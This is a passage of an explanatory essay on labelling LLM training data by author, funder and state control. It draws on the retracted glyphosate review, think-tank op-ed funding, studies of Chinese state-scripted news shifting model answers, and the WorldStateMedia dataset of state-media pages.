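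EFSA considered the ghostwriting allegations in 2017 and said that its experts had worked mainly from the original studies and raw data, and that even proven ghostwriting would have "no impact" on its assessment. The suspect reviews were two of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals. In its reply to the retraction, Bayer relies on EFSA's statement and the agreement among regulators.

Scientists outside the company gave mixed reactions in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, said that unclear authorship doesn't make the results wrong and that regulators never depended on one paper. Melanie Kah of the University of Auckland welcomed the retraction but expected little effect on current decisions. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, was more worried. He considers glyphosate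 a likely human carcinogen that poses a negligible risk through food residues but a significantly greater one to farm workers. He noted that a 2016 review for New Zealand's regulator had cited the retracted paper and reached a similar conclusion. He said both had overlooked ways of causing cancer that don't involve mutations.

An author label should therefore indicate, at most, how much independent support this one paper adds, and should not mark the paper as "false".

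### The author label in 2000, 2017 and 2025

An honest label-maker, working only from public information, would have had to write three different labels for the same text.

| | 2000 | 2017 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named authors | Williams, Kroes, Munro | Williams, Kroes, Munro | Williams, Kroes, Munro |
| Who wrote it | Presumably the named authors | Disputed: a Monsanto email indicates that staff did the writing; the company denies authorship | Monsanto staff apparently co-wrote it, in the editor's judgement; nobody has identified their parts; Bayer disagrees |
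| Company's known role | Unpublished studies and scientific support | The same, and probably drafting | The same, and possibly payment to the authors |
| Status | Published | Published, without a warning | Retracted |
| Basis | The paper's acknowledgements | Court filings | The journal's notice |

The first label was honest but badly incomplete, and in 2000 only Monsanto and the three authors could have written a better one. The third label is already out of date, because in 2026 a group of 66 researchers demanded that the journal reverse the retraction, and van den Berg refused.

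Editing one record updates the label, but a trained model has no such record to edit, because what it learned from the review and from every text that repeated its conclusion is mixed in with everything else it learned. A developer can train a new model on the corrected file or train the old one further on articles about the retraction, but neither happens automatically when a journal changes a paper's status. C4's text dates from 2019, so even a perfect label there would have described the review as disputed, and a model trained on that data could not have learned of the retraction from it.

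Retracted papers are common in training data. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and found about 12,200. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. All the retractions dated from before December 2022, so he did not search for the glyphosate review.

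Models also seem to recall retractions poorly when they have had the chance to learn of them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models from 2025, without web search, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention online. The models identified between 12% and 18% of the articles as retracted, and when they gave detailed reasons, these were usually wrong. They wrongly labeled about 0.1% of sound articles as retracted. The prompt may account for part of the failure, since the models often treated the question as being about the supplied text and answered that nothing in it indicated a retraction.

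Dated labels in the prompt help a model identify which version of a text applies. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from EU laws, one as first published and one as officially corrected, and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is about chance. When labels gave each passage's date and identified it as the original or the correction, they chose the corrected one 93% of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. These labels nearly stated the answer, and Gracia did not test labels in training data.

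For a paper's current status, checking when the model answers is clearly better than labeling in training, because the model can look the paper up and find the retraction that day. But this works only if there is a particular paper to check. If the model answers from memory that Roundup poses no health risk, having absorbed the claim from hundreds of citing texts, it has no paper to look up. Deleting the review from the training data would also leave those texts in place.

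A useful retraction label would record who made the decision, when and for what stated reason. In 2012 a team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported harm to rats from Roundup and genetically modified corn, and many scientists criticized the work. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, giving inconclusive results as the reason. Krimsky and Gillam found documents in which Monsanto staff organized the calls for retraction while keeping the company's name out of them. The journal's editor had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto in 2012, at $400 an hour. The study may well have been weak, and another journal later republished it, but a label that just reads "retracted" would not distinguish this case from the Williams review.

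### From a donor to an op-ed

Think tanks are institutes that study and argue about public policy. Their staff write many opinion articles for newspapers, and these present a different labelling problem from the glyphosate review. The person named in the byline usually did write the article, but the byline doesn't show who funds their institute.

Suppose that Norvane, a heat-pump maker, gives $200,000 in general support to the Hearth Institute, which has a yearly budget of $10 million. Both organizations are invented. One of the institute's fellows, who has favoured electric heating for 15 years, writes an op-ed for the *Ellery Courier* supporting heat-pump subsidies. The op-ed ends with the note "The author is a senior fellow at the Hearth Institute." Norvane's name is on page 31 of the institute's annual report, if it appears at all. The crawler collects the op-ed and perhaps the report,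 but nothing links the two documents. Deduplication may also delete the note about the author, because it appears under every column the fellow writes.

Labelling this op-ed "sponsored by Norvane" would be false, because Norvane did not order or see it. But leaving Norvane out would hide a fact many readers would want. An accurate label would be something like "The author's employer received 2% of its income from a heat-pump maker that year". To write it, someone has to connect the op-ed to the institute, the institute to its donors, and one donor among perhaps hundreds to the article's subject.

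Many think tanks don't publish the donor information that a sponsorship label requires. In *Big Ideas and Big Money*, Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025) rated 50 leading American think tanks for the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank. Nine (18%) were fully transparent about their donors, 23 (46%) were partly transparent, and 18 (36%) disclosed nothing. Anyone labeling text from the last group could only write "donors unknown".

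Even a complete donor list would not have revealed the best-known scandal in this field. In December 2005 Eamon Javers reported in *BusinessWeek* that the lobbyist Jack Abramoff had paid Doug Bandow, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, to write columns that favoured Abramoff's clients. Bandow admitted to writing between 12 and 24 such articles since the mid-1990s, for up to $2,000 each. He resigned from Cato, and Copley News Service, which distributed his column to newspapers, suspended it. Peter Ferrara of the Institute for Policy Innovation also took Abramoff's money for op-eds, and said he would do so again. The clients paid Abramoff and he paid the writers directly, so the money never passed through the institutes' accounts. Every newspaper that ran one of the columns published another copy that correctly named the writer but didn't say who had paid for it.

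Henry Miller, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, published an article on the *Forbes* website in March 2015 that attacked IARC's work on glyphosate. Danny Hakim reported in *The New York Times* in August 2017 that Monsanto's emails showed Miller had asked the company for a draft, which the published article largely matched. *Forbes* then took the article down. Like the deleted China Watch articles, it may still be in earlier crawls, credited to a Stanford scholar.

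A report by the House Science Committee Democrats (2018) describes Academics Review, a non-profit that Monsanto reportedly helped set up. It was run by Bruce Chassy, a retired University of Illinois professor who had received Monsanto grants. One label for the whole website would be reasonably accurate for an organization like this, but unfair to a large institute with hundreds of donors whose interests conflict.

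### Choosing people who already agree

Funded writers often reply that the money did not change their views, and they are often right. A donor who wants articles against a tax doesn't need to bribe the tax's supporters, because finding people who already oppose it is cheaper and safer, and their sincerity makes them more persuasive. The Hearth Institute's fellow would have written the same op-ed without Norvane's donation. The donation might therefore seem irrelevant, and disclosing it in a label might seem like a smear.

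In practice, selection and influence can occur together. In 2000 the oil company BP committed about $15 million over ten years to a climate research programme at Princeton. According to *How the “Wedges” Climate Paper Became a Big Oil Marketing Tool*, by the campaign group Scientist Rebellion, BP's chief scientist liked how the Princeton professor Robert Socolow analysed the energy problem without demanding an end to fossil fuels, which is an example of selection. The contract protected the researchers' independence, at least on paper. But ProPublica has since reported that BP executives helped to conceive and ghostwrite a famous paper from the programme, which argued that existing technology was enough to deal with climate change for the coming decades. Pielke, a political scientist who writes about science policy, doesn't object to a fossil-fuel company funding research, but he does object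 to the executives' undisclosed part in the paper and thinks *Science* should retract it if the reporting holds up.

Funding distorts training data even when it goes only to people who already agree with the funder, because a model learns from the amount of text and not from the number of people who hold a view. Suppose 30 of 100 economists sincerely oppose a certain tax and 70 support it. Without funding, each writes two op-eds a year, so 30% of the op-eds oppose the tax. A donor then hires 20 of the opponents and gives them time and a press office, and each of the 20 writes ten op-eds a year. The opponents now produce 220 op-eds and the supporters 140, so 61% oppose the tax, although nobody has changed their mind or written anything insincere.

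In this example, a reader would learn little from a label on a single op-ed, since the author believes what they wrote. Labels across the whole collection would let a dataset builder see that 200 of the 360 op-eds came from writers with the same funder, and give them less weight. Supporters of the tax have donors too, and labelling only one side's funding would introduce a new bias. That could easily happen by accident, because the donors are unknown at a third of the institutes.

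In some cases a sponsor buys a specific text, and selection isn't involved. In 1991 the Tobacco Institute, a trade group, paid the scientist Gio Gori $30,077 to write a paper on tobacco smoke, according to Disinformation Chronicle's *Monsanto’s Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media*. The paper appeared in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, which later published the glyphosate review, and Gori was the journal's editor-in-chief from 2002 to 2009. Whatever he believed about smoke, the institute paid for the paper, and a payer label could have recorded that as simply as it could for Norvane's paid article in the *Courier*.

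### Whether origin should matter

Many scientists reject judging a text by its source. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, a 2026 editorial by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, argues that van den Berg found no scientific flaw in the review and that retracting a sound paper is "censorship". It says critics who think the review is wrong should publish a rebuttal. The same argument applies to labels. Whether glyphosate causes tumours in rats doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence, and a model that discounts a true claim because Monsanto wrote it becomes less accurate.

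For a reader who has all the evidence, the argument is correct. If D stands for the complete data on a claim, then

P(claim | D, origin) = P(claim | D)

and the author's name adds nothing. EFSA was roughly in this position, with the original studies and raw data in its hands, so it could reasonably treat the ghostwriting as beside the point.

Most readers have only the review, and its author chose which parts of D to include. If five of 20 studies of a chemical found tumours, a review of the other 15 can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. Readers can't discover the missing five from the review itself, so they have to estimate how likely the author was to leave them out. The author's employer is evidence about that, as it was about the praise for products in the earlier calculation.

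The Williams review omitted long-term studies that were already complete at the time, though perhaps innocently. ScienceAlert quotes van den Berg's concern that the review's judgement of the cancer risk ignored these studies. Borgert and colleagues answer that the studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that Monsanto had no right to share them, and that the paper disclosed this. They add that later reviewers who did have access reached the same conclusion. Some of the later reviews they cite are by regulators, which supports their case. But they also cite the 2015 Greim review, which is now under investigation, and the 2016 supplement that Heydens edited. Greim is also one of the 66 signatories. Kaurov, Oreskes and the law scholar Jason MacLean replied that the editorial defends one ghostwritten paper "by citing additional ghostwritten papers". A reader who doesn't know who wrote the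 later reviews would count them as independent confirmation.

In pretraining, a language model has evidence much closer to an ordinary reader's than to EFSA's. Its training data includes the review, the papers that cite it and the Wikipedia articles, but rarely the raw data from the rat studies. The model can compare texts, but this helps only if their authors reached their conclusions separately. Origin labels would be most useful for showing that the same company wrote or funded several seemingly independent texts.

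Borgert also objects that everybody has an interest. He told Undark that academics get grants and publications by finding harm, so their papers deserve as much suspicion as industry's. The editorial's critics have funders too. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study, and Borgert and colleagues accuse that fund of links to litigation against industry. This is a good reason to label both sides. An earlier version of the editorial declared that its authors, like all scientists, had "myriad potential conflicts of interest", from the financial to the religious. Even if that is true, a label that fits every document doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. The published version is more useful because ten of its 66 authors report specific ties from the past five years, such as employment, consulting or legal work connected with glyphosate. It also discloses that AI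 assembled the authors' summaries into the first rough draft, which readers could not have learned from the byline alone.

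## News scripted by the Chinese state

China's central government writes some news articles and directs newspapers to print them. Both Party and commercial papers carry these scripts, and sometimes thirty or more papers do so on the same day. The newspaper named on the page is therefore often not the author. As with the glyphosate review, readers cannot tell from the page who wrote the text.

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for such text in training data and tested whether it changes models' answers. They ran six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They use the term "state-coordinated media" because people often use "propaganda" as a political weapon.

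The researchers drew their reference material from two sources. The first was an earlier study by Waight, Yuan and others, which traced 530,694 of about 10 million Chinese newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 to government scripts. The other 198,872 articles came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 622,000 articles. The earlier study used a statistical method to predict which articles were scripted, so that collection probably has some errors.

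### Finding scripts by their wording

The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from cleaned versions of Common Crawl, including the multilingual version of C4. It has 189.5 million Chinese documents. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first split each text into words, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the authors' project site. It then listed every sequence of five consecutive words and calculated how similar each document's list was to that of each state-coordinated article. If one text has a sequences, the other has b, they share k and no sequence repeats, the score is

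similarity = k / √(a × b)

The score is 0 for texts that share no sequences and 1 for identical texts. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two articles of equal length reach this threshold if they share a fifth of their sequences. A web page that contains a complete copy of a script reaches it unless the page is more than about 25 times as long as the script. Short quotations usually fall below it. For example, a 1,000-word article that quotes 100 words from a 1,000-word script scores about 0.10.

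To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both from a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 86% and the other in 95%. Most matched documents shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often on a page that mixed several kinds of content. The score also can't show who copied from whom.

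About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. For documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3.3% and 24.0%. It was highest for those that mentioned plenums of the party's Central Committee, the meetings at which the party announces major decisions. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly the average rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's web address. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 1.64% counts documents with matching wording wherever they appear, while the Wikipedia figure leaves out copies of its text on other sites. When they matched Wikipedia's text by the same method, 0.13% of documents matched, so the fairer ratio is about 12.

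Standard deduplication doesn't remove this text. The 3.1 million documents remained in CulturaX after its builders had removed duplicates. When two equally long documents share a fifth of their sequences, the shared sequences make up only a ninth of the distinct sequences in the pair. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that deduplication would treat them as duplicates is about three in ten million.

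### What commercial models had memorized

Outsiders can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data this way. But models sometimes complete a passage almost word for word, which suggests the passage was in their training data. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of the state-coordinated articles and the 1,000 most typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models from the two companies the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's ending with the real one.

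They measured edit distance, the number of characters one has to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They divided it by the length of the longer text and counted a phrase as memorized if the result was below 0.4. By this test, the models had memorized between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases.

The state phrases should have been harder for a model to guess than the ordinary ones, even if official language is formulaic. The researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million web documents, and found that about 44% of the ordinary openings had only one ending, compared with 6.5% of the state openings. The ordinary phrases included stock notices, such as the web portal Sina's statement that publishing an article doesn't mean endorsing its views. Models had memorized some of these notices,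 which indicate that a text may come from elsewhere but don't identify who wrote it.

In a harder test, the researchers took random three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models produced 50 close completions, covering 37 passages. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50. Several of the passages were messages of condolence from Xi Jinping, for instance to Lebanon's president after the Beirut explosion of 2020. Such messages hardly vary in wording, so a model may have learned the form from many of them without memorizing the particular article.

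These models are now old, and Waight and colleagues have repeated the twenty-word test and two of their other studies with newer ones on a companion site that has the same title as the article. The newer models completed the phrases much more often than the old ones did, and they still completed state phrases at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text. Memorization is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the text changed any answer about Chinese politics.

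### Scripted and unscripted news from the same newspapers

To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of an existing model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. Training a large model twice from scratch, with and without the scripts, would be ideal but is very expensive. They trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of Chinese documents. The table gives the answers of the original model and the three copies to one question, shortened and translated from Chinese.

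| Text added | How the researchers chose it | "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random web pages | From CulturaX, without state-coordinated text, matched to the scripted articles by length | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | From the same pool of 46 newspapers as the scripted articles, matched to them by topic, year and length | No, its political system is a hybrid |
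| Scripted news | Articles that the earlier study had traced to government scripts | No, it is a democracy |

Each copy trained on 64,000 examples, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They gave every version, and the original model, the same brief training in following instructions, mostly in English. Then they asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the further-trained model's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, each model's answer should be judged more favourable about half the time.

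All three sets made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. After only 6,400 examples, the model trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. This percentage doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were, but scripted news also had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own.

The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most relevant to author labels because it comes closer than any other part of the article to isolating the effect of who wrote the text. The two sets had different effects on the model, although both came from the same pool of state-controlled newspapers. A label with the newspaper's name or the label "state-controlled" could not have separated them, but a label that recorded the real author could have.

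The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of who wrote an article. The topic categories were broad, such as "local politics", so the government may have scripted articles about the party's achievements while reporters in the same category wrote about road repairs. Scripts also repeat the same phrases across many newspapers, and a model learns repeated phrases more easily. The researchers removed duplicates, but much of the repetition may have survived. The measured difference therefore combines the effect of authorship with the effects of the author's choice of subject, the wording and perhaps the repetition. Separating these would require scripted and independent reports of the same events.

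Even if the author matters only through such choices, an author label could still be useful, since the model could use it to identify texts by someone who made those choices. But Waight and colleagues didn't train a model on the scripted articles with their real author named at the top, so the experiment can't show whether a label would have reduced the effect.

Individual answers also follow the pattern less consistently than the averages do. When asked whether China's local elections are fair, the model trained on random web pages answered that they are and described the electoral system as multi-party. The model trained on unscripted news also answered that they are fair, but then listed several problems, including government influence on the results.

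One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected that commercial models learn from huge, varied collections in which state text is a small part, whereas this small model's extra training contained almost nothing else. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large part of what CulturaX has on Chinese leaders and institutions, and that the model went through instruction training after the scripts. They agreed that nobody can reproduce commercial training without access to the companies.

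The referee's point about the size of the effect is strong. The model saw the scripts late in its training, and later examples tend to have more influence than earlier ones. The effect was also smaller when the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese, so a company's later training can probably weaken it. They reached the same conclusions with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, but that is also a small model. The result suggests that state scripts can shift a model's answers, and can do so more than other news from the same papers. It can't show how far they have shifted any commercial model.

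### Asking in Chinese and in English

In the Llama experiment, the scripts had the strongest effect when the question was in Chinese and the next strongest when it was in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. The effect was weaker in English. If commercial models have learned from Chinese state text, they should therefore describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

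Waight and colleagues first tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a preregistered study. They asked it 70 questions about China in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which was the original. On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

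The researchers then used language models as judges so they could ask more questions and test more models. The table shows how often the answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's more capable model had the larger gap. The gap also appeared in all four models when the questions came from real people, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

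Scripts are only one possible cause. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of China than people who write in English, even without official direction. English text about China may also be unusually critical. Comparing languages can't separate these causes. Several models were also kinder to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which fits state media somewhat better than ordinary patriotism, because Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments. But ordinary Chinese writers may share those sympathies.

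A company's choices can have a larger effect than the language of the question. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. In the re-run on the companion site, every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages.

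### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the press causes the gap, a similar gap should appear in other countries too. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. One government's media policy can therefore affect much of the text in that language. They asked the same four models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the gaps with each country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

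Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the models were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly less favourable in the national language. In the re-run with newer models across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

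Even a strong correlation could have other causes, because countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many ways. If a country's critics live in exile and write in English, the same gap could arise without any scripted articles. But the pattern held when the researchers used Spanish in place of English, so it doesn't depend on the views of English-language writers. It also held with other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, so it's unlikely that some languages simply produce more favorable answers about every government.

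A government can make the text about itself more favourable by publishing its own articles or by censoring its critics' articles, and a model trained on the result may be equally favourable in either case. Labels can help only with the articles the government published, because a dataset builder can't label criticism that censors deleted before the text was crawled. Removing the state's articles from the training data wouldn't restore that criticism either.

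Official text can also be useful. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues asked three models when children should receive particular vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries. The models most often gave the US schedule, whatever the language. For doses that a country schedules differently from the US, GPT-4o gave the local timing about 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived in that country, and about 17% if 98% did. When it gave the local timing, the health ministry's text made the answer more appropriate for a local parent. Models sometimes named the ministry as their source without being asked, but the researchers didn't test whether those attributions were correct.

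### Where the matched text was published

Labeling everything on a list of government and news websites would be the easiest way to label state text, but it would miss 88% of the matched documents in Waight and colleagues' first study. They checked the documents' addresses against China's government domain and a commercial list of 3,383 news sites in mainland China, and only 12.2% of the documents were on a known government or news site.

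It would also label many pages without such text. The same sites accounted for 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, whether or not they matched. From these figures one can work out roughly how much the host reveals:

P(match | known site) = 0.122 × 0.0164 / 0.0764 ≈ 2.6%

P(match | other site) = 0.878 × 0.0164 / 0.9236 ≈ 1.6%

Knowing that a page is on a government or news site therefore raises the probability of a match only from 1.6% to 2.6%. The label would be a poor guide to whether a page has wording from a script or the party's app. It wouldn't always be wrong, though, because many of the other pages on those sites may still be state-controlled in a looser sense.

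The true share on government and news sites may be somewhat higher than 12.2%, because the list is probably incomplete. The researchers also had to leave out two of CulturaX's five source collections because they lack reliable addresses. The share was higher among documents on political subjects, but still a minority. Even so, a label based on the host is unlikely to work.

The ten domains with the most matched documents included Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and the central government's site, as well as a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The ten had only about 21,000 of the matched documents in total, so the rest were spread over a very large number of sites. Waight and colleagues think that some of these sites were required to carry the scripts, but that the matches more often came from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet.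 News outlets abroad may also quote scripted articles directly.

Showing sources when the model answers has the same weakness. A user who asks about a party plenum and gets a link to the machine manufacturer's site would have no reason to suspect that the government wrote the relevant paragraph. Waight and colleagues argue that a language model "severs information and opinion from their source", but much of this text was already separated from its source on the web before any model trained on it.

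Removing the matched documents would cut the Chinese text by only 1.64%. But it would delete almost a quarter of the documents that mention a Central Committee plenum, and with them much of the record of what the party announced. A model trained on the remaining text might be less likely to praise the party but also less able to explain its policies.

Text matching is a better basis for a label than the host, because it can identify a passage's likely author wherever the passage appears. The label should go on the matching passage rather than the whole page, since many of the pages also contain other text. "Wording shared with a government script" would be more accurate than "written by the Chinese government", because a match does not show which text was copied from the other. Matching requires a collection of texts whose author is already known, and it misses paraphrases and translations.

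Advertisers' articles could be traced in the same way. In the earlier example of forty copies of one Norvane article, a dataset builder could match the texts and apply the sponsor label from the ten copies with a notice to the other thirty. The builder would have to do this before removing duplicates, since that step could delete every copy with the notice.

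## Labelling state-owned outlets in a web crawl

A dataset builder can list the news sites that a government owns or controls and label every page on them. This takes much less work than matching web pages against a government's scripts, which someone first has to collect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) did this for most of the world. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages, nearly all graded by how much control a government has over the outlet. Nobody seems to have come closer to labelling a whole web crawl by sponsor.

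### From outlets to labelled pages

The grades come from State Media Monitor, a database whose researchers judge each outlet on funding, governance and editorial control. Its paper *The State Media Matrix* gives the criteria. An outlet counts as mainly state-funded if direct state support is at least half its budget. It counts as state-managed if the government owns most of it or appoints most of its board on political grounds. Editorial control, the hardest of the three to assess, means journalists can't decide on their coverage independently.

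The results combine into seven grades. The government controls the coverage in three (state-controlled, captured public and captured private) but not in the other four, where it may still fund the outlet, manage it, or both. Li and colleagues merge the seven grades into two, "controlled" and "independent", for most of their analysis, but the published dataset keeps all seven.

These grades therefore record more than a payer label would. This is useful because a government can fund a broadcaster without controlling its editors, or control a newspaper that it neither owns nor funds. State Media Monitor cites reports that Hungary's government controlled nearly 500 outlets through a foundation, although the state did not officially own them.

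To label the outlets' pages, Li and colleagues had a language model propose web addresses for each outlet's channels and newspapers, then checked them by hand. This gave 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets in 173 countries. They then took every page with a matching address from FineWeb, whose English text runs from mid-2013 to mid-2025, and from FineWeb2, whose text in other languages ends in mid-2024. Dropping countries with few pages and languages with little text left 136 countries. The method needs no new crawl and works on any dataset that keeps web addresses, including C4.

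Like any label based on the host, these labels miss articles that a state pays other newspapers to carry, such as those in China Watch. The list also includes only current web addresses, so it misses older pages from outlets that have since changed theirs.

### How much of the crawl is state media

In WorldStateMedia, controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But state media as a whole made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, after a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Controlled outlets' share of all English pages therefore rose much less, from about 0.14% in 2013 to about 0.18% in 2025.

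| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The share of English text from controlled outlets hardly grew between these two dates, but the share from independent outlets fell by about 95%. Li and colleagues identify two abrupt changes. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, and the researchers think this is because publishers blocked web crawlers.

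They inferred this cause from the page counts, but other evidence supports it. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should stay away from. Among sites with such a file, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. That study didn't compare independent state media with controlled ones, so its support is indirect. Still, when a public broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its work, outlets that want to be crawled make up a larger share of the remaining text.

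A high controlled share is also to be expected given how many outlets are controlled. State Media Monitor (2025) classed 512 of the 606 outlets it surveyed that year, or 85%, as captured or controlled. The 2013 share was low, at 39%, because a few independent broadcasters in countries like Britain, Australia and Canada supplied so many of the English pages.

The denominator for each of these shares includes every kind of web page, from recipes to product listings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that news pages would be a better denominator, but did not calculate the share of news. News made up about 9% of the tokens that Wettig and colleagues sorted. If it makes up the same share of English pages, state media supplied roughly 2% of English news in 2025.

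Repetition gives some of these articles extra weight. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so the same article can appear many times. The 79 million English pages in WorldStateMedia have only 21 million distinct addresses, an average of almost four pages per address.

State media matter much more in languages with little text on the web. The last column of the table is the share of state media multiplied by the fraction of state media that comes from controlled outlets.

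| Language | Pages from all sources | From state media | From controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
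| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The true controlled shares for Uyghur and Belarusian may be higher, because about 40% of the state media pages in each language come from outlets without a grade. The Uyghur figure of 17.8% amounts to only about 30,000 pages, which a few busy newsrooms could produce. In Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, most state media pages probably come from foreign broadcasters, since Nigeria's own outlets have only 323 non-English pages in the dataset.

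A list of state outlets can miss much of the state-coordinated text in Chinese. Waight and colleagues found wording from state-coordinated articles in 1.64% of Chinese documents, about eight times the share that Li and colleagues found on state outlets' sites. The two teams searched different collections and counted different things, but the gap fits the earlier finding that most of this wording appears outside state outlets' sites.

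### When a grade changes

Voice of America (VOA) is a US government broadcaster for foreign audiences. It belongs to the US Agency for Global Media, which State Media Monitor graded as independent, though state-funded and state-managed, from 2022 to 2024. State Media Monitor changed the grade to state-controlled in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to all years, so the change moved about 9.2 million English pages, about 12% of the English part of WorldStateMedia, from "independent" to "controlled".

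The trend doesn't depend on the regrading. When Li and colleagues used the 2022 grades for every outlet, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%. But the regrading is a problem for the labels on individual pages. The non-English text ends in mid-2024, so all of the agency's pages in it predate the regrading and the events that led to it. Training a model on these labels would teach it that a government controlled the reporting in a 2014 VOA article, when the label reflects what happened to the newsroom eleven years later.

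Those events are well documented, though parts are disputed. State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), updated in October 2026, begins with President Trump's March 2025 order to cut the agency to its legal minimum. In January 2026 NPR reported that a manager had urged editors at VOA's Persian service not to book guests who might criticize Trump. Four VOA journalists sued in March, alleging that management suppressed coverage and made VOA publish White House talking points nearly word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

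The profile also limits the grade to the agency's own broadcasters, VOA and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia are separate non-profits that the agency funds, and the profile calls for assessing them individually. Li and colleagues' table of outlets gives all four the same grade.

People could also have disputed the earlier grade. A media scholar notes in *Trump silences the Voice of America* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2025) that critics had often questioned the independence of the agency's outlets, partly because they had to carry government editorials. The scholar still distinguishes them from state-controlled media because their editorial systems protected them from interference.

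A label that named only the funder would have stayed accurate for longer. "Funded by the US government" was true of VOA in 2014 and is true today, whereas "independent" and "controlled" are judgements about a particular period. A builder who uses these judgements should store the year of each grade and match it to the article's publication year. Li and colleagues plan to get the full history of grades for this purpose. Even then, an outlet can drop out of the list. According to State Media Monitor's *United States of America (USA)* (2026), the public broadcaster PBS left the database in 2025 and returned in 2026, after the editors reconsidered its exclusion.

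### Asking who owns disputed land

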